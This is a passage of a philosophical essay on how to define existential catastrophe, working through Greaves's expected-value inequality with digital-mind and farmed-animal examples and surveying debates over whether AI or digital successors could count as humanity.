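The disadvantage is that Hana and Sam can accept the definition, agree on every fact, and still disagree about which events are existential catastrophes. One reader of the LessWrong announcement complained that the definition made everything depend on the word "value", which was "opaque, slippery", and said that proof of Christianity being a hoax would then be an existential catastrophe for Christians. Another objected that the definition seemed to rely on something close to utilitarianism. The person who replied on behalf of Cotton-Barratt and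 Ord said that which events count does depend on a moral framework, which seemed appropriate, but not on any specific one, and conceded that avoiding this dependence was a point in favour of the extinction definition. A reader then pointed out that a new world war might seem good to some believers in the Rapture.

It is also unclear whose values the definition refers to. If "we" means whoever is speaking, Hana and Sam aren't contradicting each other, just as two people aren't when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". If it means everyone alive today, their dispute is partly about what most people care about, and a survey might help settle it. Hens would then count only as much as people care about them. If the phrase is a casual way of referring to what is truly valuable, Hana and Sam have an ordinary ethical disagreement and at least one of them is wrong.

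On the first two readings, a being can be a beneficiary only if somebody else cares about it or it can speak for itself. An emulated physicist could use the definition and insist that her own welfare matters, but an emulated mouse would have to rely on somebody else caring about it. Torres's suggestion to define the threatened group by whom we care about has the same weakness.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, accept that the expected-value definition is "value-agnostic" in theory, but they think this neutrality can hide a researcher's values instead of removing them. Bostrom's commitment to moving beyond present human biology is at least explicit, so readers can reject it. Cremer and Kemp also object that the definition is too vague for rigorous risk assessment, since it doesn't specify how large a loss has to be. An earlier wording, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, referred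 to the loss of "most expected value", which suggests more than half and is more definite than "a large fraction".

Cremer and Kemp would rather study how likely extinction is separately from which futures are good. Hana and Sam could then work together on the chance that a virus kills every human, and argue separately about how bad that would be. This separation helps less with the exploited minds, because Hana and Sam would have to settle part of the ethical argument before they could agree that there was a risk to study.

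Greaves is less worried about the disagreement, since it will arise under either kind of definition. With a descriptive definition, people can agree on which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad they are, while with an evaluative one, they can agree that existential catastrophes are terrible and disagree about which events qualify. Greaves doesn't think either kind is clearly better for discussion.

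Torres compared five definitions in 2019 and tentatively concluded that the choice should depend on the context. For the public, Torres preferred to define existential risks as risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. For scholars, Torres thought that "a significant loss of expected value" might be the most effective definition for establishing the field as a legitimate scientific and philosophical one. The public definition covers only disasters that happen to humans, though it is easier to explain. The scholarly definition could also cover a future in which humanity thrives but keeps trillions of other minds in misery.

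Some scholars who use expected value do name a subject. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that altruists should look beyond existential catastrophes to smaller but lasting changes in the future's value, including those caused by decisions about the legal rights of digital beings. It proposes a category of "grand challenges", for which the threshold is a change of one part in a thousand in the expected value "of Earth-originating life". This subject is broader than Bostrom's because the life doesn't have to be intelligent.

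## Greaves's repair: measuring the loss against human extinction

Greaves also names a subject, to deal with a problem raised by aliens. In the earlier example, humanity's future was worth 100, and alien civilisations would produce 900 whatever we did. Under the 2015 definition, an existential catastrophe is the loss of a large fraction of the total, which includes the aliens' 900 even if they never hear of us. Humanity's 100 may be too small a fraction of that total for human extinction to count as an existential catastrophe.

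Greaves therefore adds the words "of the future of humanity", so that we compare the loss with the expected value of our own future and not with all the value there is. Greaves wants this value to include effects on non-humans, and to exclude only future value that has nothing to do with whether humanity continues. The life of a hen on a farm counts, because there would be no farm without us, but the lives of the uncontacted aliens don't. If we met the aliens and made their lives better or worse, that difference would count too.

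Greaves then defines the value of humanity's future as the amount of value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. In the example, the total is 1,000 if we survive and 900 if we don't, so our future is worth 100, and extinction destroys all of it. Greaves doesn't explain why the extinction has to be painless, but otherwise the measure would also include the suffering it caused.

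Because this value is a difference, nobody has to decide which state of the world counts as zero. Temperature works the same way. If it is 10°C outside and a room cools from 20°C to 15°C, the room has lost half its warmth relative to the outdoors, and the fraction is the same in Fahrenheit. But it makes no sense to call a 20°C room twice as warm as a 10°C one, since in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50. In Greaves's definition, the baseline is a world without humanity, just as the outdoor temperature is the baseline for the room.

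### The inequality

In slightly simplified notation, an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if:

E[V] − E[V after C] > α(E[V] − E[V after X])

- V is the value of a whole possible history of the world, including everything that happens to anyone whose welfare matters.
- E stands for expected value, so E[V] is the expected value of V as things stand.
- C is the event we are classifying, and E[V after C] is the expected value on the supposition that C happens.
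- X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity.
- α (alpha) is a large fraction, less than 1. Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable, and thinks some vagueness here is a good thing because the concept itself is vague.

The left-hand side is the value lost because of the event. The bracket on the right is the value of humanity's future. So an event qualifies if it loses more than a fraction α of the value that painless extinction would lose.

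The inequality doesn't quite match the verbal definition. Suppose humans contribute 100 to the value of the future, and wild animals contribute 300 whether or not there are any humans. Something kills the animals but leaves civilisation intact. Under the verbal definition, this isn't an existential catastrophe, because the animals' 300 was never part of the value of humanity's future. In the inequality, the loss is 300 and the benchmark is 400 − 300 = 100, so the event is three times as bad as human extinction. This happens because the subtraction removes the animals' value only from the benchmark, and the left-hand side still counts it. An exploding star that killed all the uncontacted aliens would also qualify, which is presumably not what Greaves intended. To make the two versions agree, the left-hand side would have to count only losses of value that depends on humanity.

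Greaves uses expected value because actual value produces odd results. Suppose you help somebody across the road. This slightly changes when various people meet, which changes who is born, and a century later one of the people born as a result sets up a permanent world dictatorship. If a catastrophe is whatever actually brings about an enormous loss, then your help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this only "arguably a little strange", and points out that it gives nobody a reason to stop helping, since not helping might equally have led to disaster.

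Counting only what is bad in the event itself would avoid this result. The count would include the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami, which were part of the tsunami, but not the dictatorship that followed from crossing the road. However, it would also exclude the standard examples, because most of the loss from human extinction is spread over the millions of years afterwards. Using expected value avoids both problems, since nobody could have predicted the dictator from the road crossing.

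### Learning about a catastrophe and causing one

Expected value depends on probabilities, and Greaves uses *evidential* ones, meaning how likely something is given the evidence a person has. To see how an event would change these probabilities, we have to suppose that it happens and work out what follows, rather than observe the change afterwards, because after an extinction nobody is left to have any evidence.

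We can do this in two ways. *Conditioning* treats the event as something we learn. *Counterfactual imaging* treats it as something brought about, and changes only what the event would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with two players who think exactly alike but have no contact. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other does, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate.

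Greaves prefers imaging because of a case called *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world and uses powerful AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. Then the secret gets out. Suppose that, on people's earlier evidence, there was a 90% chance of a free future worth 100 and a 10% chance of a future worth nothing, for an expected value of 90. If we condition on the discovery, expected value falls to 0, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. If we use imaging, it stays at 90, because revealing the lock-in doesn't create it. Greaves thinks the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only informed people of it, but allows that someone could reasonably disagree.

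The distinction between conditioning and imaging also applies to exploited minds. Suppose scientists discover that programs people have been running for decades are in agony. This discovery could be an existential catastrophe if the loss is measured by conditioning, but not if it is measured by imaging. With imaging, the discovery may even raise expected value, since people who know about the agony might stop it.

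Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities to get a similar result. Greaves considers this too, but finds it hard to say which objective probabilities to use. Those of fundamental physics won't work, because if physics is deterministic, the future that actually happens has always had a probability of 1. We could use the chances from everyday descriptions of the world, such as the even chance that a coin lands heads, but there are many levels of description between atoms and governments, and it is hard to say which to choose.

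Evidential probabilities also have a drawback. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone knows it, supposing in 2023 that it began does not change the probabilities, so the takeover does not seem to count as a catastrophe. Greaves replies that we should judge the takeover by the evidence people had before it happened.

### Does "potential" mean anything more?

Greaves argues that "potential" is best understood as expected value. If it meant the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would leave humanity's potential almost untouched, since the best future could still happen. Yet the concept is surely meant to cover such a takeover, which is so bad because it shifts most of the probability from very good futures to very bad ones. Expected value measures exactly that shift. Greaves also rejects the reading on which potential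 is what we could expect if humanity acted as well as possible. Having rejected both alternatives, Greaves recommends dropping the word "potential" from the official definition.

Greaves says this argument isn't watertight, and someone might resist it in the case of the exploited minds. Suppose people could free their digital workers at any time, but have grown so used to cheap labour that there is a 99% chance they never will. Suppose also that a future in which the workers are freed is worth 100 and one in which they aren't is worth −20. The expected value is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−20) = −18.8. Anything that made people this unwilling could qualify as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition, but Ord could say that humanity still has its potential and is failing to use it.

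"Potential", unlike expected value, therefore lets us distinguish a civilisation that can't do better from one that won't. The distinction matters if we want to know whom to blame, but it makes little difference to the workers.

### Humans 100, digital minds 400

In an invented example, humans contribute 100 to expected value over the whole future and digital minds contribute 400. If humanity went extinct, nothing of value would remain. An event then removes all the digital minds, present and future, and leaves the humans as well off as before.

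The loss is 500 − 100 = 400, and the benchmark is 500 − 0 = 500, so the event destroys 80% of the value of humanity's future. The event is an existential catastrophe if α is 0.5, because the loss exceeds 250, but not if α is 0.9, because the loss would have to exceed 450.

If V leaves out digital minds, expected value is 100 both before and after the event, so the loss is zero and no choice of α makes the event a catastrophe. The inequality doesn't specify whether V includes digital minds, since V stands for whatever is valuable. Greaves clearly intends V to include non-human welfare, but someone who cares only about biological humans could use the same inequality and get the opposite answer.

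The example also assumes that X, the imaginary extinction on the right-hand side, eliminates the digital minds. It does if they are intelligent, because Greaves uses "humanity" as an abbreviation for Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. If "humanity" instead meant *Homo sapiens*, and the digital minds could survive without humans, their 400 would remain after the extinction and the benchmark would be only 500 − 400 = 100.

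| Event | Loss | Share if X removes humans and digital minds | Share if X removes only humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds disappear, humans carry on | 400 | 80% | 400% |
| Humans disappear, digital minds carry on | 100 | 20% | 100% |

The bottom row, the case of the conscious successors, isn't an existential catastrophe on Greaves's reading of "humanity", even with α at 0.5. On the narrow reading it has to be one, because the event is the benchmark. The two readings give the same benchmark only if the digital minds would die with us, for example because only humans could maintain the power stations.

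Simple digital minds make it harder to settle this by definition. Suppose the 400 belongs to happy mouse emulations on self-repairing, solar-powered computers. They are sentient but not intelligent, so X doesn't remove them even on Greaves's reading. They count towards the value of humanity's future if they need people to keep them running, but otherwise they are in the same position as the uncontacted aliens.

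How realistic is a ratio of four to one? In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields, and asked them to assume that somebody creates the first conscious machine-learning system by 2040. The median forecast was that digital minds would together have as much capacity to be benefited or harmed as a billion humans within five years of that system's creation, and as a trillion humans within ten. A trillion is about 125 times the present human population, so digital minds would then have over 99% of the combined capacity. If they also had that share of the value, losing them would be an existential catastrophe at either value of α.

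These forecasts are very uncertain. Some respondents expected the growth to take centuries, and the average answer for a trillion, excluding those who said never, was about 500 years. Capacity for welfare is also different from welfare itself, and the experts disagreed on whether digital minds' lives would be good on balance. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) gives more modest figures of hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050. Shiller counts systems by outward traits such as stable goals and personality, without assuming that they feel anything. With those numbers, humans and digital minds might have roughly comparable shares, and the choice of α could decide the matter.

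### Humans 100, farmed animals −150

In another invented example, humans contribute 100 to the value of the future, and the animals they farm contribute −150, because the animals' lives are miserable. The total is −50. If humanity went extinct, the farms would close and the total would be 0.

The benchmark is now −50 − 0 = −50. With α at 0.5, an event is an existential catastrophe if its loss is greater than −25. An event that changes nothing has a loss of 0, so it qualifies. An event that relieves 20 points' worth of the animals' misery has a loss of −20, so it qualifies too. Human extinction has a loss of −50, so it is one of the few events that don't qualify.

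Greaves's definition uses premature extinction as a benchmark for how bad an existential catastrophe must be, and Greaves explicitly assumes "for simplicity" that premature extinction would be enormously bad. If it wouldn't be, an event could meet the definition without being very bad.

The philosopher May (2018) tentatively rejects the assumption in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, arguing that human extinction might be both a tragedy and a good thing. Humans cause immense suffering to animals through climate change, habitat destruction and above all factory farming. Our extinction would mainly mean the loss of art, science and an advanced capacity for wonder. May thinks we shouldn't sacrifice even one innocent person to save Shakespeare's works. It is then hard to see how those works could justify the suffering of so many animals, unless animals matter far less than we do. May doesn't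 think that people now alive should die, since they have much to lose, but only that it might be better if no more people came into existence.

This argument doesn't establish figures like 100 and −150. May weighs animal suffering against human culture but says little about the ordinary happiness of human lives, which for a utilitarian would make up most of the 100. May also sees no reason to think that factory farming will diminish any time soon, but figures for the whole future depend on what happens much later. As Bostrom and colleagues pointed out, a rich enough society might end factory farming even if it cared only slightly about the animals. But a definition that assumes May is wrong will be of little use for discussing May's view.

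The sign of the benchmark also depends on how much weight animals get. Browning and Veit consider it uncontroversial that animal welfare should count for something, but they don't insist that it count equally. If we give the animals' misery half weight, it contributes −75, the total is 25, and the benchmark is positive again. But with α at 0.5, any event that reduces the total by more than 12.5 now counts as existential, including one that makes the human future just over an eighth worse. So even a positive benchmark can cause trouble, because smaller setbacks count as existential as human happiness and animal misery come closer to cancelling out.

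The benchmark also depends on what happens after extinction. The example so far includes no wild animals, but forests would presumably grow back over the farms. If the wild animals that moved in had lives worth −80 in total, the benchmark would be −50 − (−80) = 30, and human extinction would be bad.

In note 6, Greaves suggests a different benchmark for people who think that, because of what humans do to animals, human extinction wouldn't be bad. They could measure the scale of a catastrophe against the intrinsic value of human lives alone. In the example, this benchmark would be 100, so with α at 0.5 an event would have to cause a loss of more than 50. Greaves doesn't work this out in detail. For the table, we assume that only the benchmark changes, so an event's effects on animals still count towards the loss.

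| Event | Cost | Catastrophe with the extinction benchmark? | Catastrophe with the human-lives benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | Yes | No |
| The animals' misery falls by 20 | −20 | Yes | No |
| Humanity goes painlessly extinct | −50 | No | No |
| The animals' misery doubles | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| A dictatorship reduces the human contribution to 0 | 100 | Yes | Yes |

Someone who agrees with May would probably want the results in the right-hand column, where the dictatorship and the expansion of farming are catastrophes and extinction isn't. The animals no longer help to set the standard, but harm to them can still make an event meet it. If we also left them out when measuring an event's loss, doubling their misery would count as no loss.

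This benchmark depends on whether "human lives" includes digital minds. If it means only biological lives, the benchmark in the earlier example falls from 500 to 100, and the loss of the digital minds rises from 80% of the benchmark to 400%. Greaves suggests this benchmark only as one example, and expects the right one to depend on *why* someone thinks extinction wouldn't be very bad.

### The permanence condition

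Greaves's preferred definition adds the word "permanent" because of the sadist described earlier, who tortures an astronomical number of people this century but leaves no lasting damage. Greaves calls this case *Short-lived astronomical suffering*.

Suppose the future is worth 100, nearly all of it after the year 2200, and the victims' lives are worth −100. The sadist's actions reduce expected value from 100 to 0, exactly as much as painless extinction would, so the case satisfies the inequality. But the future from 2201 onwards is still worth about 100. Greaves points out that the loss is permanent in one sense, since it will always be true that the future *as seen from the 2020s* lost a large fraction of its value. To exclude the case, we have to require that the future as seen from each later time has also lost a large fraction of its value.

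The condition excludes such cases no matter how large they are. If the victims' lives were worth −1,000, the event would be ten times as bad as extinction but still would not count as an existential catastrophe.

Requiring permanence might also seem to bring back the problem that Cotton-Barratt and Ord were trying to solve. In their Example B, people have a slight chance of escaping a dictatorship, and if they do, the loss was not permanent. Greaves's discussion suggests an answer. Because escape is unlikely, the takeover lowers expected welfare at all later times, while the sadist's crime lowers it sharply but briefly. If "permanent" describes the drop in expected welfare as people should estimate it at the time of the takeover, the takeover qualifies whether or not anyone later escapes.

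The later species also produces a dip, though a very long one. In comments on Greaves's paper, Vasco Grilo welcomes the permanence condition because it would exclude human extinction followed by the evolution of another intelligent, sentient species. Grilo estimates that after a repeat of the impact that killed the dinosaurs, there would be about a 0.05% chance that no such species ever evolved. The estimate assumes that one takes 132 million years to appear on average, and that the Earth has a billion habitable years left. The 132 million is double the 66 million years between the dinosaurs' extinction and us, a single case that we were bound to observe because we are its result. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) calls the chances of humanity re-evolving "miniscule".

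Without the permanence condition, extinction would still count as an existential catastrophe even if Grilo's optimism were right. If another species would almost certainly replace us and do as well, painless extinction would cause very little loss, but that loss would still be 100% of the benchmark, because the benchmark is the loss from human extinction. Extinction could then fail the inequality only if X also ruled out any replacement.

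### Minds that can be copied

Greaves excludes the sadist case as unrealistic. But Greaves also says that narrowing a definition this way relies on one's own beliefs about the world, and that someone with different beliefs might not want to do it.

For biological victims, Greaves is surely right. Greaves and MacAskill use estimates that the Earth can support about 10¹⁰ human lives per century. Their most cautious estimate of the number of people still to come is 10¹⁴. A sadist who tortured everyone on a full Earth for a century would therefore have about 10¹⁰ victims, only a ten-thousandth of that number.

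Digital minds remove most of the practical obstacles. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Digital minds could also run thousands of times faster than ours, and perhaps feel misery beyond anything humans can. Including digital life raises the estimate for the Earth to 10¹⁴ lives per century. One century of torture at full capacity would then involve as many lives as the cautious estimate for the whole human future.

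This might happen even without a sadist. Shulman and Bostrom describe how economic pressure could lead companies to keep replacing obsolete minds with newer ones, erasing the old ones and creating vast numbers of very short lives. Some experts in Caviola and Saad's survey thought that intense suffering during training might outweigh everything digital minds feel afterwards. In one of the survey's scenarios, people create a million digital minds without realising it and stop once they understand what they have done. A million is far too few to matter on this scale, but their misery would make welfare drop sharply before it recovered, as in Greaves's example.

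But copying also makes the benchmark larger. The cautious figure of 10¹⁴ is based on the assumption that there will never be digital minds, so it is the wrong comparison for a crime against digital minds. If they are possible, and the Earth supports them at full capacity for the same ten thousand centuries, the future contains 10¹⁸ lives. A century of torture is again only a ten-thousandth of the total. Faster computers don't change this, because they speed up happy minds as much as tortured ones. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, which allows for the chance that humanity settles space, is at least 10²⁴ lives.

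So a short period of torture could rival extinction only in special circumstances. The torture might be thousands of times worse than an ordinary good life is good, which some people who give priority to suffering would accept. Or humanity might otherwise have few digital minds, perhaps because most people think it wrong to make them. The benchmark might then be close to 10¹⁴ lives, and somebody who ignored the consensus could reach it, but only by taking over something like the whole planet's capacity for a century. The experts' median forecast is a trillion human-sized minds ten years after the first digital mind. Over a century, that many minds would provide only 10¹² century-long lives, 1% of the number needed.

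Copying therefore makes Greaves's case unlikely rather than impossible. Anyone who thinks the case is likely enough to worry about can drop the word "permanent" and keep the rest of the definition.

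## Whether the subject must be biologically human

On Greaves's reading of "humanity", every human could disappear without an existential catastrophe, as long as intelligent, sentient digital minds survived and accounted for most of the future's value. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2024) disagrees in *‘Humanity’*, where she defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". On her definition, humanity would be extinct in this scenario, however well the digital minds were doing.

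A dictionary would define humanity simply as all living human beings. On that definition, humanity dies out with the last *Homo sapiens*, but Finneron-Burns thinks it could end while people are still alive.

### Two survivors, a virus and a dictatorship

In *Last Man Standing*, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman alive. They can feed themselves and have children, but they can't rebuild the population. A utilitarian might be glad that they are happy, but Finneron-Burns doubts that this would console anyone who works on preventing extinction. She can't say how many people it takes to make up humanity, just as she can't say how many grains of sand make a heap, and she takes this as a sign that humanity is more than a number of people.

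In *The Stupid Virus*, an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason. People stay healthy and go on having children, but complex language, art and science disappear. The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Finneron-Burns discusses, has a milder case in which people are as clever as we are, but each generation inherits no culture and knows nothing of the people before it. Frick says that the species survives without much of what we mean by "humanity".

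In *Hell on Earth*, people can still reason, but they all live wretched lives, perhaps because of a climate disaster or a world dictatorship.

Finally, Finneron-Burns imagines that everyone uploads their mind to a machine, or that conscious AI takes our place. The machines make discoveries, enjoy culture and have emotions. They don't catch diseases, and they may have much more free time than we do.

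| Case | Human bodies | Reason and culture | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Man Standing | A few | Little chance of further progress | Unlikely |
| The Stupid Virus | Billions | Gone | Perhaps some contentment |
| Hell on Earth | Billions | Reason remains | Gone |
| Uploads or AI | None | Intact | Possibly better than ours |

Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity has ended in all these cases. But Bostrom and Ord can treat the first three as existential catastrophes without redefining humanity, because their definitions also cover the loss of humanity's potential. (The virus would even count as an extinction under Bostrom's note 13, since nobody could develop a science any more.) The result differs only when machines replace humans.

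Including flourishing in the definition also makes extinction oddly easy to reverse. If doctors on a remote island cured the virus after fifty years, or rebels overthrew the dictator, humanity would return from extinction, which is normally permanent. It seems more natural to say that humanity survives in Hell on Earth but has lost much of what made its survival desirable. Finneron-Burns considers this possibility, but she wants a definition that reflects what people value about humanity.

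### Why bodies?

Finneron-Burns accepts that anyone who insists on human bodies has to explain why those bodies matter, apart from what people can do with them. She compares humanity to a forest. We can value a forest without wanting more forests, but we have to plant new trees in it because the old ones die. Humanity likewise continues only if there are new humans.

The comparison doesn't settle which trees to plant, though. If beeches gradually replace the oaks, there is still a forest. Someone who loved its shade and birdsong might hardly mind, but someone whose family had looked after the oaks for centuries might mind a great deal. Finneron-Burns similarly says that it might not matter to the universe whether humans or robots do science and make music, but it might matter *to us*, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

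Whether kinship ends with our species is less clear. Torres imagines that *Homo sapiens* might evolve into a wiser species, *Gedanken experimentus*. Finneron-Burns writes in a note that most researchers on existential risk presumably wouldn't mind such a change, which suggests that people don't care about preserving the species itself. If so, "human bodies" should include the bodies of our evolved descendants. But then the definition allows a lot of biological change, and its supporters need to explain why it can't also allow a change in what those bodies are made of.

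### If the abilities and the welfare survive

The case for accepting machine successors goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity's survival matters because of what humans can do and how well their lives go.
2. Artificial successors could do the same things and have lives at least as good.
3. Having a human body makes no difference in itself.
4. So if these successors replaced us, everything that makes our survival matter would continue.

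Parfit's two camps could both accept the first premise, since one cares about happiness and the other about the sciences, the arts and justice. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024) defends a narrower version, that our reasons to prevent extinction come only from the welfare of future lives. It argues that any additional values will conflict with welfare and that we have no plausible way to settle the conflicts. People who value humanity as a shared project, as Robert Adams does, would reject the premise because they care who carries the project on.

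The second premise is about what engineers could build. Lavazza and Vilaça propose that, if the Earth became uninhabitable for carbon-based life, we might create silicon successors with human-like cognition. We would give an AI system as much knowledge as possible and the behavioural dispositions typical of humans, rather than upload anyone. But a machine that behaves like us may not feel anything, so people who tried this could create unconscious successors by mistake.

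Bostrom supports the third premise when he says that the species concept doesn't match what we have reason to value, and Ord supports it when he counts new moral agents as part of humanity. Finneron-Burns can accept that the premise is true from the universe's point of view and still deny that it is true from ours.

The conclusion follows, but it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose your grandmother dies and an equally kind and clever stranger moves into her house. The street has as much kindness and cleverness as before, but you have still lost your grandmother. The two sides disagree mainly about whether humanity is replaceable in a way that your grandmother isn't.

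### Shiller's artificial replacement

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) goes further and argues that we should bring about the replacement. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including the ability to fall in love or enjoy a mathematical proof. Shiller also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our faults, such as ageing, cruelty and bias against outsiders.

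Most people think it would be wrong to make ourselves slightly better off if doing so made life much worse for future generations, for example by heating the planet. They think this even though our choice affects who is born, so the people in the hotter world would not otherwise have existed. Shiller argues that if we accept this, we should also accept that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we would give up comparatively little.

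The argument also relies on land, energy and raw materials being limited, and on humans needing a lot of them. Shiller says that if the same resources could support artificial lives much better than ours, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and use the resources for those lives.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways of replacing humanity, and suggests that each human generation could be much smaller than the one before. The last humans wouldn't have to be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial progeny. People could still have a right to have children. Shiller claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but not that we have an obligation to do it.

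One objection is that struggle and imperfection make life deeper. Shiller replies that we could give the machines the ideal amount of both, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had it. Another is that we could improve humans instead, but Shiller thinks it would probably be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that weren't designed for repair. To the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, Shiller replies that machines could be more varied still, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

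A small community of biological humans might satisfy Finneron-Burns's definition even if machines used nearly all of the Earth. Ten thousand people living well on an island, with their own schools, laboratories and orchestra, would have human bodies, reason, culture and flourishing. So a definition can require biological humans without requiring that they have much of the future. Hana, who cares only about the lives of biological humans, would call this outcome an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition.

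In a footnote, Shiller mentions a stronger thesis and calls it about as plausible: we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals, and use the resources for artificial creatures. On this view, the loss of the animals would be a deliberate policy and an improvement. Anyone who accepts Shiller's argument about humans needs a reason not to extend it to gorillas and whales.

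Shiller accepts that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that we owe much to future generations, or that we will ever be able to make artificial minds or know that we have made them. They could also say that humans have some valuable quality that nobody can replace, though Shiller thinks it would be arbitrary to choose our naturalness as that quality.

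What counts as a small sacrifice is also open to question. If people care very much that humanity should continue, ending it is a large sacrifice for them, even if they live out their lives in comfort. Shiller finds this attachment understandable but compares it to biases in favour of one's own race or sex.

### "Which side are you on?"

Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice*, published in a 2006 collection, denies that loyalty to our species is a bias of that kind. Williams begins by rejecting the idea that anything is important from the point of view of the universe. People who favour humans can therefore say that humans are "more important to us" without claiming that humans are more important than other creatures in absolute terms.

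Critics call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism and sexism. Williams thinks it works differently. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they couldn't just point to someone's race or sex, so they made false claims about people's intelligence or character. "It's a human being" can serve as a reason without any such supporting claim. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send for the fire brigade without asking how rational or self-aware they are.

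Williams also asks why abilities such as rationality and self-awareness should matter if being human doesn't. We could answer that we value these abilities, but we value human beings too. Or we could answer that the universe is better for containing them, but then we are relying on cosmic importance again. This is a problem for the first premise of the argument for machine successors, which assumes that caring about bodies needs a justification and caring about abilities obviously doesn't.

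In Williams's best-known example, benevolent aliens arrive who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans collaborate and others resist. Williams then supposes that the aliens decide things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. He thinks people who reject all loyalty to the species might have to agree, and that the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Shiller's machines are in much the same position as the aliens, except that we would have built them.

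Williams regards concern for animals as part of being humane, and says critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies. But animals can't ask us to justify ourselves, so he thinks humans "will always act as their trustees", and the only question is how we should treat them. That makes animals beneficiaries, in the terms used here. An emulated physicist, like the aliens, could argue back, and we would have to decide how to live together.

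Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu. Savulescu objects, among other things, that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and sexism, ignores how arbitrary species membership is, and relies on internalism, a disputable view that roughly ties a person's reasons to what already motivates them.

The complaint about arbitrariness is hard to dismiss for uploads. If your neighbour uploaded her mind, she might still remember your birthday and ask after your children the next day. If loyalty grows out of a shared life, it is strange for it to end overnight because she has no body. Williams's argument works better for machines that have never been part of our lives, but those machines could use the same argument to favour themselves. His view allows us to take our own side, but it doesn't show a neutral observer that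 our side is better.

Nina Panickssery, who opposes replacement, agrees in *Why I am not a successionist* (2025) that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires "biological meat-humans". Panickssery's objection rests on a preference for our own kind, like preferring family members to strangers with similar traits. This is a good reason to object, but it doesn't make replacement a loss from everyone's point of view.

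### Abilities can put humans second

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, explain why it is risky to defend humans' priority by their abilities, even though nothing else on Earth can do science or debate justice. If our superior abilities give us priority over animals, then machines with superior abilities should presumably have priority over us. We could reply that humans are just above a threshold beyond which greater abilities add no priority, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find that "suspiciously self-serving".

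Relying on sentience may be no safer. By one estimate, there are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, insects together have the same capacity as 10¹³ humans, over a thousand times the present population. Anyone who thinks moral concern should be proportional to this capacity might have to give insects priority over humans.

Their paper reviews recent books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, who all stop short of such conclusions. Birch wants citizens' panels to decide which precautions are proportionate, and the reviewers point out that panels of humans will tend to favour humans. Sebo thinks people may eventually have to live mainly in service of other beings, but that for now we can give ourselves some priority, partly because we need to look after ourselves to help anyone else. Keane, an anthropologist, expects some cultures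 to treat AI systems rather like gods. The reviewers add that worshippers might put an AI's interests ahead of human ones.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue only that, if certain common moral principles are correct, human priority is under serious threat. They leave readers free to accept the result or reject the principles, and don't say that we should put humanity second. They also raise, without endorsing, the possibility that we have a duty to create superior beings, "after which we can bow out".

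Humans can also survive while having a low priority. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine people living modestly as maintenance workers on a planet covered in server farms, which have a 1% chance of containing a hundred trillion blissful minds. On Finneron-Burns's definition, whether *humanity* survives there would depend on whether the workers were flourishing.

### The argument over "AI successionism"

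Whether AI should replace humanity is now also a public controversy. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes AI successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct. The article reports from an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity, where one speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, objected that AI could be "just a tool for us".

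Successionists may disagree about what makes an heir worthy. The title of Daniel Faggella's interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, *Martin Rees - If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes consciousness a condition. Elon Musk mentioned no such condition in an October 2026 post that called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). A bootloader is a small program that starts up a computer's main system. The scientist Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to the humans, or whether the superintelligence would feel anything.

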